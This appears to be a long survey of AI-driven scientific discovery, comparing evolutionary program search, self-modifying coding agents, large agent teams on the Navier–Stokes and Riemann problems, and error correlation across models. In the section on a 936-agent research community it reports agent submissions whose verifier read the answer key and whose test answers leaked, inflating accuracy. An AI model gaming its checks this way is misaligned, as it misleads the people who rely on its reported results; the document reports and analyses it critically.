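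ShinkaEvolve also had only one run per problem, because of the expense. It may not be the strongest evolutionary system to compare against. In *CodeEvolve* (2025), another island-based system beat both ShinkaEvolve and the similar OpenEvolve on six of nine problems under matched conditions. But those comparisons were among evolutionary systems, so they don't show that islands beat simple sampling.

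### When separate populations help

Wang, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models*, compared different ways of dividing a population directly. Their system, EvoDiverse, borrows a method from physics called *parallel tempering*. It keeps a "cold" population, which strongly favors high-scoring parents, and a "hot" one, which gives weaker candidates a better chance. At intervals it proposes to exchange a cold candidate x₁ with a hot candidate x₂. If h is an error to be minimized, it accepts the exchange with probability

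min{1, exp[−ξ(β₁ − β₂)(h(x₂) − h(x₁))]},

where β₁ and β₂ set how strongly each population favors good scores, with β₁ the larger, and ξ is a number that EvoDiverse adjusts to keep exchanges at a steady rate. If the hot candidate is better, the exchange always happens. If it is worse by 1 and ξ(β₁ − β₂) is also 1, the exchange happens about 37% of the time. Good candidates therefore tend to move to the population that refines them, while unusual ones survive elsewhere.

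For circle packing, every method had 1,000 evaluations and the same language model.

| Method | Best total | Diversity of programs |
|---|---|---|
| One population | 2.4986 | 0.61 |
| Two islands with frequent exchange | 2.4247 | 0.48 |
| Two isolated populations | 2.4105 | 0.76 |
| EvoDiverse | 2.5461 | 0.78 |

Dividing the population made the results worse unless the exchange worked well. The islands copied from each other so often that they became nearly identical. The isolated populations stayed different, but each had only half the evaluations and could not use what the other found. All four totals are well below the 2.636 that other systems reach, so the experiment mostly measures early progress. It is still useful evidence because the isolated populations were much more diverse than the single one but produced a worse packing.

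The benefit was clearer when the researchers wanted several good answers. EvoDiverse searched for molecules that might act on the protein JNK3 and found about 90 distinct promising candidates, compared with about 50 for a single population. Its top ten also had higher average predicted activity (0.74 against 0.66). On a second protein, GSK3β, EvoDiverse and the single population had the same top-ten average, 0.82, and two isolated populations did slightly better at 0.85. Additional candidates are useful to a chemist even if the best score doesn't improve, because the first choice may fail in the laboratory.

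Tanveer (2026) found in *LEVI* that the value of diversity depends on the problem. The LEVI system first asks a language model for several programs that differ in structure, and it keeps some even if they score poorly. It then sorts programs by features of their code and behavior, as in MAP-Elites. Tanveer compared it with three other systems, using the same small model and 750 evaluations, over three runs each. On the task of ordering database transactions efficiently, LEVI scored 67.6 and OpenEvolve scored 59.9.

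Two ablations separated the effect of the starting programs from that of the sorting. The second task was scheduling computing jobs on cheap machines that may become unavailable.

| Version of LEVI | Ordering transactions | Scheduling jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 68.3 | 50.2 |
| Less informative sorting | 68.0 | 45.2 |
| Without the varied starting programs | 62.8 | 42.3 |

Finer sorting helped with job scheduling, where several families of algorithms could work. It had little variety to protect in the transaction task because one family dominated. Results on both tasks depended more on the starting programs than on finer sorting, although removing those programs took away several extra attempts as well as variety.

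No single number of islands was best in *AdaEvolve* (2026) either. The system gives more of its budget to islands that are improving and adds a new island if all of them stall. When progress stops, it also asks a language model why the current approach is failing and what else to try. Its ablations covered circle packing and a signal-processing task, smoothing a noisy series of measurements without adding delay. The table shows averages over three runs.

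| Version of AdaEvolve | Circle packing | Signal processing |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 2.629 | 0.718 |
| Always two islands | 2.619 | 0.551 |
| Always five islands | 2.589 | 0.609 |
| No suggestions of new strategies | 2.521 | 0.548 |

Two islands did better than five on circle packing but worse on signal processing. The signal-processing difference is uncertain because the five-island runs had a standard deviation of 0.081. The full system's figure may also be too high, since the main results for what appears to be the same setting give 0.718 for the best run and 0.698 for the average. The experiment didn't include a single-island version, so it tests how to divide a population and can't show whether a population is necessary.

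Suggesting new strategies made more difference than changing the number of islands. In one circle-packing run, progress stopped at a score of 2.541 until a single model examined earlier failures and suggested a standard numerical method for adjusting the circles. The next program scored 2.610. A population could also have found that method by chance.

### A good start or a varied one?

In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026) tested diversity more systematically. They built 12 simple search systems by combining four ways of prompting a model with three ways of choosing earlier programs. They compared these with *parallel sampling*, in which the model repeatedly tries to improve the same starting answer and never sees its other attempts. The five tasks included circle packing, finding a short route through 100 cities and writing instructions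 for a model that solves arithmetic problems. On each task, every method could generate the same number of tokens.

On every task, some searches that built on earlier answers beat parallel sampling, but different ones won on different tasks. Parallel sampling did worse than most of them on the route problem and better than most on circle packing.

The searches that built on earlier answers also tended towards *mode collapse*, in which new candidates become more and more alike. If a prompt keeps showing the model its own recent work, the model keeps producing variations on it. Advocates of populations would predict this and expect more diversity to help. Sakarvadia and colleagues tried rejecting exact duplicates, rejecting programs that were too similar, and asking another model whether a program was meaningfully new. These filters usually increased diversity but did not consistently improve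 the best score. Three established systems designed to preserve variety, including ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, also failed to beat the simple searches consistently.

They argue that collapse does harm only when a search settles on a bad approach. A search that has found a good approach may benefit from concentrating on it. The scores of the first 15 candidates often predicted how well the whole run would do.

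They therefore spent part of each budget on parallel sampling, kept 15 of the best results and started the step-by-step search from those. This beat either method alone with the same total budget. Removing near-duplicates from the starting group sometimes helped, but requiring much more variety lowered the group's average quality and led to worse results. They gave the three established systems only the best candidate from the parallel stage, and final scores rose by 2 to 21%. Finding that candidate still required generating many others.

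This seems to conflict with Tanveer's practice of keeping weak but unusual starting programs. Both studies found that the start of a search matters a lot. Tanveer didn't compare his varied programs with an equally large group chosen only for quality, so his ablation can't show that the weak ones were useful. Sakarvadia and colleagues made that comparison more directly and found that choosing for quality with a little variety worked best. Their result may not hold for problems that need several very different approaches, such as Tanveer's job-scheduling task.

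### Agents that rewrite themselves

An archive has a clearer advantage when a search can damage its own ability to continue. Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues (2025) studied such a case in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They started with a coding agent, a language model with software that lets it read files, edit them and run tests. The agent changed that software while the model stayed the same. Each new version attempted a set of programming problems and entered an archive if it still worked. The system could choose any version in the archive as the parent of a new one, but it favored those with high scores and few descendants.

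Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test that uses real software problems. Its ancestors included versions that scored lower than their own parents. When the archive was removed, the system always modified its most recent version and made much less progress, because a bad change affected every later attempt.

That is good evidence that being able to return to an earlier version helps. It is weaker evidence that diversity helps, because a single line of agents could also undo bad changes if it saved its best version.

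Later work gives more reason to keep agents that don't score best, since they can lead to better ones. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025), Wenyi Wang, Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues found that an agent's own score was a poor guide to how good its descendants would become. They chose parents partly by how well the whole line of descendants was doing, and got better agents with less computing time than the earlier system. *Hyperagents* (2026), by Zhang, Clune and others, extended self-modification to tasks outside coding and did better with open-ended exploration than without it.

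### Training one model on one problem

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul et al., 2026) introduced TTT-Discover, the closest rival built on a single optimizer, which trains the language model itself on the one problem it is trying to solve. In each of about 50 rounds, the model makes 512 attempts, an evaluator scores them, and reinforcement learning makes successful attempts more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes the average score, but this version gives extra weight to the best attempts, because one excellent answer is enough.

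TTT-Discover used an open model to lower AlphaEvolve's bound for Erdős's minimum overlap problem from 0.380924 to 0.380876. The problem asks how to divide a list of whole numbers into two equal groups so that no difference between members of the two groups occurs too often. TTT-Discover also set records on an inequality problem, in writing fast code for graphics processors, and on several other tasks. Each problem cost a few hundred dollars.

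This shows that training one model towards one goal can compete with evolving programs around a fixed model. But TTT-Discover also keeps an archive of earlier solutions and chooses which ones to start from, balancing high scores against neglected alternatives. In an ablation on one GPU task, removing this reuse hurt performance more than removing the training. Its results also can't be compared fairly with those of the $20 searches, because TTT-Discover spent more than ten times as much and used a different model.

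### Where a population repaid its cost

The evidence for maintaining a varied population is best on tasks where several different approaches remain plausible, such as job scheduling, and on tasks where the user wants several different answers, such as drug discovery. In self-modification, keeping earlier versions clearly helped, but the main ablation doesn't show how varied those versions had to be. On circle packing, a good starting program or one useful idea usually mattered more than additional islands, and dividing a small budget between populations could make the result worse.

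Most of these comparisons matched compute, but they measured it differently. Wang and colleagues and Tanveer matched evaluations, Sakarvadia and colleagues matched tokens, and Gideoni and colleagues matched money in one domain and time in another. Tanveer's headline claim that LEVI is several times cheaper than rival systems comes from a comparison that used different models and published scores, so it is weaker evidence than his controlled runs. *AdaEvolve* reports that its system averaged 61.3 on 172 programming problems, while its language model alone averaged 20.6. But the system made 50 model calls per problem and the model alone made one, so that gap can't be credited to the population.

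Even the matched comparisons usually leave out the work of choosing the number of islands, the rate of exchange between them and the features that define a grid. Gideoni and colleagues had to adjust ShinkaEvolve before it could compete with simple sampling. A fair assessment of a population should count that work, just as a fair assessment of any of these discoveries should count the months that experts spent formulating the problem.

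Nearly all the systems that did well generated many candidates and reused some of them, so a single unbroken line of improvements is a poor model of how discovery works here. But one controller with one language model was enough to run most of these searches, and the more complicated methods of keeping candidates separate helped only on some tasks.

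## Do larger teams of AI agents make more discoveries?

A fixed program controlled when the code-evolution systems called a language model and what they showed it. AI agents have more freedom. They can read, run code and message one another for hours, so a developer can add agents to a team much as a laboratory hires staff. In September 2026, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a famous mathematical problem, and they solved it in under four days. The result seems to support using large teams, although OpenAI was testing what its newest model could do rather than the effect of team size.

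### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could develop a *singularity*, where the fluid's speed grows without bound in a finite time. A real fluid can't do this, so the equations would stop describing it. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

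The agents proved that it can happen. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a solution in which a smooth outside force sets a fluid moving from rest. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches, speeding up as it shrinks, while the fluid's total energy stays finite. The proof is also written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

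OpenAI organized the work roughly like this:

1. It divided the agents into groups of different sizes. Agents could message others in their own group, read a stored copy of the internet and run code.
2. It gave different groups different versions of the problem. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down.
3. It also set some easier problems. On one of these, nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and proved that the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity (a fluid's internal friction), can break down without any outside force.
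4. It then moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler result in their prompts.
5. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches. After some time it used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.
6. It switched the agents to a further trained version of the model when one became available.

This is similar to the islands in code evolution. The winning group alone had about 10,000 agents, and it had received ideas from other groups.

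The proof came about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. On this problem, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, which are short pieces of text. If 10,000 agents had worked throughout, each would have written about 13 million tokens and sent a message about every 48,000 tokens. A single agent working at the same pace would have needed about 100 years to write as much.

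Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The agents wrote 300 billion tokens across all the problems they tried. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) prices these tokens at $15 million, using the public rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million at that rate, but the agents ran on an unreleased model whose real cost may be quite different.

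OpenAI's account leaves out how the 10,000 agents divided the work, how many worked on the approach that succeeded, and how many repeated what others had already tried. OpenAI reported no attempt on Navier–Stokes with fewer agents, so we can't tell whether 1,000 or even 100 would have been enough. The team had advantages besides its size, including the Euler result, the ideas collected from other groups, and a model that OpenAI calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Isolating the effect of team size would require running the same model on the same problem with, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents and the same total number of tokens.

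The Euler proof is the closest available comparison with a smaller team. It took about 5,000 agent-hours, while 10,000 agents working for 88 hours would amount to 880,000. The two problems differ in difficulty, so these numbers don't measure what the extra agents contributed. But a team one hundredth the size did make a major discovery, which the larger team then used as a stepping stone.

### Two mathematicians and a stronger result

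OpenAI began its effort on September 1, after hearing a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium problems. The rumor turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who were collaborating privately. In August they had proved that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth outside force, but they hadn't solved Navier–Stokes.

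Buckmaster and Alpöge took their approach from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem includes a term for an outside force, which most experts leave out because they expect it to make no difference. According to Scientific American, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa saw a way to use this term to make the equations break down. Buckmaster and Alpöge spent most of a year extending the method with the help of language models, and progress was slow until the breakthrough in August.

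By November, Alpöge and Buckmaster had gone further than OpenAI's proof. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician in this area, reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they proved, again with heavy use of AI, that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force. This implies that a breakdown with a smooth force is possible, since zero counts as a smooth force, but OpenAI's result doesn't imply that an unforced breakdown is possible. Alpöge and Buckmaster built an approximate solution numerically and then proved that an exact one exists close to it. Tao calls this one of the approaches that people had expected to work.

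So two people and their AI tools could reach a stronger result than OpenAI's 10,000 agents had. But the two had ten more weeks and already knew that a forced breakdown was possible. Tao also doesn't mention how many agents they used, and "heavy" use of AI could mean one long conversation or many agents working in parallel. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the best number of agents.

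The episode is better evidence of what prompted OpenAI's effort. The company had a powerful new model, but it tried all the open Millennium problems because of a rumor about two independent researchers. Willison suggests that knowing an unpublished solution exists may now be enough to prompt millions of dollars of spending to find it first. Here the rumor had this effect even though it was wrong about which problem the two had solved. The two efforts may also not have been fully independent. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but it can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

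### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, makes a precise prediction about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge proved it and the broader generalized Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Within a day, two organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library had checked all 17 million lines of the proof, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026).

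*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's letter about the proof, which describes a different way of working from OpenAI's. Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified version of the problem, and he guided Claude to a setting where the same combination might work for the full problem. Claude then proposed many of the later steps, some of which astonished him. He writes that "this time Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

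A person chose the direction, and the model did much of what followed. But the result didn't come from one optimizer alone. Alpöge's timeline of the advances covers 41 days, from a result that OpenAI announced on October 6 to his own proof on November 16, so the work drew on that of a rival company. "Claude" can also mean several agents, because one copy can direct others.

An earlier attempt at Anthropic to prove the Riemann hypothesis shows how such a division of work can look. The hypothesis is the claim that certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on one line. Anthropic reports that in August an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove this but raised the proven minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) reproduces the work of one sub-agent during that project. The Claude copy in charge told the sub-agent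 to develop a particular idea. The sub-agent found that the idea led nowhere, used the same mathematical object for something else and reached a result by a route its instructions hadn't suggested. This took about three and a half hours and 53 tool calls.

That example slightly favors having several agents, since one Claude copy could assign each approach to a fresh copy. But a single agent found this step by departing from its assignment. The other agents may have helped by trying approaches that failed, or they may have contributed nothing.

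These successes show that very large teams can make important discoveries, and the Euler proof shows that much smaller ones can too. We can't tell from these results how discoveries increase with the number of agents, because no two of them involved the same model working on the same problem. They are also a selected sample, and counting only the solved problems would make large teams look more reliable than they are. OpenAI tried all the open Millennium problems, and its agents wrote more than half of their 300 billion tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes.

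People also posed all of these problems, and stated them precisely enough for a computer to check an answer. Solving them is different from open-ended discovery, in which the results must also be learnable for an observer. The Riemann proof currently does badly on this condition. Alpöge's attempt at a version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it unreadable. Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reports a similar complaint from mathematicians about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) describes a project that mathematicians have since organized to extract a readable argument from the Riemann proof. The proof might become learnable with enough work, but adding more agents to the search doesn't by itself make the results easier to understand.

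### A community of 936 AI scientists

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint that Samuel Schmidgall, Rehaan Ahmad and 41 co-authors released on alphaXiv in November 2026, tested what a large community of agents would do when, as in most research, they had no finished statement to prove. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents in 35 laboratories run by people produced 936 studies. The project began with one laboratory and grew to five, then 35.

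*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a project in which human operators provided hardware and budgets and chose research topics, but were to leave the coding, debugging and editing to the agents. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The agents posted their studies to a shared server, reviewed one another's work and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created. Most studies examined language models small enough for other agents to rerun the experiments.

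The agents were good at checking results against code and data. Before publishing, 20 of the first laboratory's 62 agents openly corrected their own claims, making 32 corrections in total. Agents that audited headline findings recomputed them from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested. The agents also reported many failures, and only 22.6% of the studies supported their main hypothesis.

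One laboratory founded a journal whose agent referees wrote 1,408 reviews for $52.65. During a pause in refereeing, the agent editor read the code behind three submissions and found a serious problem in each. In one, the program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that test answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, the submission's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

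Referees who saw only the text and ran no code did much worse. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The editor concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". Another editor turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data. Of these, 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 minor ones overturned the main conclusion.

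The agents also often misunderstood their results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they took this as proof that there was no effect. At one point, agents plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily catch such mistakes, because many of the agents ran on related models and missed the same things.

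New ideas were rarer. In one comparison, two Gemini models rated 202 agent studies and 202 similar human preprints on a ten-point scale, with authorship hidden.

| Quality | Agents' average minus humans' average |
|---|---|
| Claims that match the evidence | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigor | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to reproduce the work | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

The difference in novelty is small, and the measurement may be unreliable. The two judges read only text, and all 21 text-only judges tested in the same project failed a basic check using text with scrambled words. A low novelty score from such a judge is therefore weak evidence that a paper contains few new ideas.

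A second comparison found a much larger gap in continual learning, the study of how to train AI models on new material without making them forget the old. Of 166 human papers accepted at major conferences, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' 125 main studies on the topic. The human papers were also far more likely to propose a fix that beat the strongest existing method (76% against 11%). Most agent studies only identified a problem in a test that the agents had built themselves.

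This comparison is unfair to the agents in one respect, because conferences select papers partly for novelty and positive results. The agents' studies weren't filtered this way, and their community credited negative results as much as positive ones, so some of the gap would remain even if agents and people had equally good ideas. But selection seems unlikely to explain the whole difference between 90% and 20%, especially since the agents rarely turned their findings into methods others could use.

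The study's findings on how the agents worked together are more relevant to team size. There was little sign that the community built on its own discoveries, because chains of studies that cited one another were no longer than expected by chance. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring. The agents' overall advantage in the blinded ratings came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. The other 34 didn't differ significantly from the human preprints. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents still needed human guidance.

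A community of 936 agents can produce many more studies in twelve weeks than one agent could. But nobody gave a smaller team the same total budget, so the study can't show whether the larger team made more discoveries per dollar. It does suggest that adding laboratories was less useful than adopting one laboratory's way of working.

### One agent or several on the same budget

Controlled comparisons are easier on smaller tasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, from December 2025, tested 180 combinations of task, model and team structure, with the same tools and token budgets for single agents and teams. It compared five arrangements:

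- **Single:** one agent did everything.
- **Independent:** several agents worked separately, and the system combined their answers.
- **Centralized:** a coordinator gave the agents work and checked what came back.
- **Decentralized:** the agents discussed the task directly with one another.
- **Hybrid:** a coordinator directed the agents, who could also talk among themselves.

The effect of a team depended heavily on the task.

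| Task | Best-known team result compared with a single agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 80.9% better with a coordinator |
| Finding information on the web | 9.2% better with direct discussion, 0.2% better with a coordinator |
| Step-by-step planning | 39 to 70% worse with every kind of team |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because one can examine revenue while another examines costs. In the planning task, each step depends on the one before. Agents that split it up use part of a fixed budget to explain the situation to one another and have less left for solving the task. Teams also did comparatively badly on tasks that required many tools, for much the same reason.

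Coordination tended to help little or not at all once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a task's problems. By the study's measure, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, while those with a coordinator amplified them 4.4 times. A team therefore seems most useful when the work can be divided, a single agent usually fails, and there is a way to catch mistakes.

The Navier–Stokes search arguably met all three conditions. Different groups could try different approaches, a single agent would presumably have failed, and Lean could check the final proof. But the 2025 tests used older models and questions with known answers, so the 45% figure may not hold for research. The earlier comparisons in *PACE* gave broadly similar results, with many teams losing their advantage when a single model could use the same budget to answer repeatedly.

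In a newer comparison that comes closer to discovery, *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) introduced a team of agents that organizes itself for long series of experiments and compared it with Autoresearch, a simpler system in which one agent tries one change after another. According to a summary by Scripps AI Enablement, the team started from an earlier best score of 0.9777, where lower is better, and reached 0.9730 with seven improvements in 93 experiments, while Autoresearch found no improvements in 100.

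That is good evidence that the team used its experiments better, but not that it was more efficient overall, because agents can use a lot of computation discussing what to try before each experiment. In real research, though, experiments are often the expensive part, so a team that thinks longer and tests less may still be worth its cost.

The team also improved a method for predicting how changes to a protein affect its function. It developed the improvement on one protein interaction, where the correlation between predicted and measured rankings rose from 0.747 to 0.840. Without further adjustment, the same method raised the average correlation over 217 data sets from 0.657 to 0.700. The improvement was therefore more than a lucky fit to one problem, which was a flaw in many of the agent designs that Gideoni and colleagues tested. However, this result was not compared with a single agent's.

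Ha (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, also finds that organization matters. Ha argues that fully autonomous research agents consider too narrow a range of ideas and then make small improvements to their initial ideas, a weakness they share with hill climbers. His system has a controller that manages parallel agents and checks their work at every stage. His tests removing parts of the system suggest that reliability depends on this coordination as well as on the underlying model. These results support organizing a team well, but they don't show that a larger team would do better.

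### Do more agents add ability or only speed?

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that running many agents in parallel can dramatically increase what AI can do. On this view, more agents mostly finish the same work sooner, and running a million copies of a model won't help if the model can't produce the idea a problem needs.

Even the gain in speed is limited by *Amdahl's law*, a standard result in computing. If a fraction s of a job has to happen in sequence, N workers can finish it at most 1/(s + (1 − s)/N) times as fast as one. If 1% of a research project must happen in sequence, 100 agents could finish it about 50 times as fast as one agent, and 10,000 agents about 99 times as fast. Multiplying the number of agents by 100 would therefore only about halve the time. The formula also leaves out the time agents spend communicating, which slows large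 teams further.

Returns also diminish if the agents make separate attempts and someone picks the best. The table shows how far above average the best attempt would be if the quality of attempts followed a normal distribution.

| Independent attempts | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best, in standard deviations | 0 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 | 3.85 |

Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 improves the expected best attempt by 0.73 standard deviations. A new model whose average attempt was one standard deviation better would add more, with no extra agents. This calculation is simplified, and occasional brilliant attempts could make large numbers of attempts more valuable. But it supports the idea that a better model can help more than a much larger team. OpenAI's account fits this, since the company says the new model's sudden improvement, along with the rumor, led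 it to try the Millennium problems.

The best reply is that speed and ability are hard to separate when success is rare and easy to check. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a proof in 88 hours. If 100 agents work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1%. With 10,000 agents, it is about 63%. One agent could reach the same 63% chance by trying 10,000 times, but that would take about a century. Someone who needs the proof this year could get it from the 10,000 agents, but almost certainly not from one.

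This reply requires the attempts to be reasonably independent. If there is a 50% chance that the model has a blind spot that makes every copy fail, the team has at most a 50% chance of success, however large it is. The reply also requires a reliable way to recognize success. Lean provides one for proofs, but the 936 agents had nothing comparable for deciding whether a research question was interesting.

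Agents that combine partial results can also do better than picking the best of many separate attempts. In the 50-bit puzzle discussed earlier, combining solved blocks from different starts took far fewer tests than waiting for one start to solve the whole puzzle. If research problems have a similar structure, agents that share useful pieces could solve problems that separate attempts would practically never solve. This is a stronger reply to Naam than the argument about repeated attempts, because it explains how a team could do more than work faster.

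There is some evidence that larger teams of AI agents make more discoveries. OpenAI's agents used the Euler result and ideas from other groups, and the AutoScientists team kept finding improvements where the simpler system found none. But the citation chains in the 936-agent community suggest that sharing a server isn't enough, and its controlled trials suggest that sharing scores can make agents explore less. The gains from a larger team seem to depend on whether the agents try different things and whether anyone can tell which partial results are worth passing on.

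## Are many copies of one model a diverse population?

The copies in a large team, such as the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, all start with the same *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds, but they can still behave differently. A language model chooses each piece of text partly at random, so two copies with the same prompt soon write different things. Developers can also give copies different instructions, roles, tools or documents. Over a long task, each copy builds up a record of what it has tried, and one that has spent three hours on a failed proof will probably suggest a different next step from one that has just begun.

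All copies of a model learned from the same data, so they tend to lack the same knowledge, prefer the same approaches and accept the same faulty arguments. Random sampling helps only with ideas the model had a realistic chance of producing.

### A ceiling on what copies can do

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a problem lies in a model's blind spot, where every copy fails. Otherwise, each copy has an independent 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one of n copies succeeds is then

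0.7 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ).

With 100 copies this is 44%, and with 1,000 it is 70%. Even a million copies can't exceed 70%.

Now suppose 500 of the 1,000 agents run on a second model that is equally good but has independent blind spots. The chance that the problem falls in both models' blind spots is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, and the team succeeds about 91% of the time. The table also includes a weaker second model, whose copies each have a 0.1% chance of success outside its blind spot.

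| Team | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 44% | 70% |
| Two equally good models, half the agents each | 48% | 91% |
| The same, but with a weaker second model | 30% | 78% |

Mixing models matters much more in the large team. With 100 agents, the main problem is too few attempts, so replacing half of the agents with a weaker model makes the team worse. With 1,000 agents, the first model has done nearly all it can, and even a weak second model helps if it misses different things.

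The gain shrinks if the two models tend to be blind to the same problems. If r is the correlation between their blind spots, the chance that both are blind is 0.09 + 0.21r. For 1,000 agents split between two equally good models, the success rate falls from 91% at r = 0 to about 80% at r = 0.5 and 74% at r = 0.8, and at r = 1 the second model adds nothing.

Real blind spots are less sharply defined, because a better prompt or another agent's partial result can make a problem solvable. The calculation also assumes that someone can recognize a correct answer. But it still shows the need to measure how often different models fail on the same problems.

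### How often models fail together

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this with up to 67 models from 21 providers. A system that only picks one of the models' answers will be wrong whenever all of them are wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed the share of questions that at least one model gets right.

| Test | Models | Best single model | At least one model right | Questions all models missed |
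|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 83.6% | 94.8% | 17 of 330 |
| Hard programming problems | 18 | 82.5% | 92.1% | 5 of 63 |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 84.6% | 100% | 0 of 130 |

The models' failures in mathematics were far from independent. If each of 67 models had just a 20% chance of solving a problem, and their failures were independent, all of them would fail on only about three problems in ten million. In the test, they all failed on about 5% of the problems. Some of these failures may come from bad luck or grading errors, so the share of problems that none of the models can solve is probably below 5%.

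The science result depends on the format. Chen also asked 79 of the questions without the answer choices, and a panel of five AI judges graded the replies. For 10 of the 79, no model gave a correct answer, although every question in the multiple-choice version had been answered correctly by at least one model. When dozens of models choose among a few options, one will usually be right by luck. Discovery doesn't come with a list of options, so the version without answer choices is the better guide.

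Researchers usually report how strongly the errors of two models correlate, but these pairwise correlations don't determine how often a larger group fails together. Suppose each of three models is wrong half the time and every pair's errors are uncorrelated. If the three models' errors are independent, all three fail on one question in eight. But with the same pairwise correlations, they never all fail if the number of wrong models is always even, and they all fail on one question in four if it is always odd.

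Errors in separate answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 for a group of different models with similar accuracy. When Chen combined three answers, the mixed group beat the best single model by an average of 2.7 percentage points. But mixing models of unequal quality often made results worse. On the harder of two tests, majority votes by all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models scored an average of 10 points below the group's best member, because two weak models can outvote a strong one. A reliable checker, such as one for mathematical proofs, avoids this problem because the group then needs only one correct answer.

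Models from different companies may also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined three data sets, the largest covering 349 models. In one data set, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although the companies had disclosed no direct relationship between the models. Two wrong answers to a four-option question would match about a third of the time by chance. More accurate models also tended to agree more often when both were wrong. If this continues, changing suppliers may add less diversity as models improve, though there will also be fewer errors to correct.

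### Similar answers to open questions

Open questions have no single correct answer to count errors against, so Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar the answers were. They took 100 real requests with many good answers, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and collected 50 responses to each from 25 models. Another model turned each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers scored how similar these lists were. The score is 1 when two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. Responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

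Responses from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. The 50 most similar responses to a request came from an average of about eight models. In one example, two models from the same company produced the same nine-word motto.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that responses to unrelated requests are a poor comparison, because any two sensible answers to the same question will share a topic and some vocabulary. They looked instead at pairs of responses that answered the same question with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and 20 to 32% scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of response pairs scored above 0.8,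 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. A gap remains, but it is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggested.

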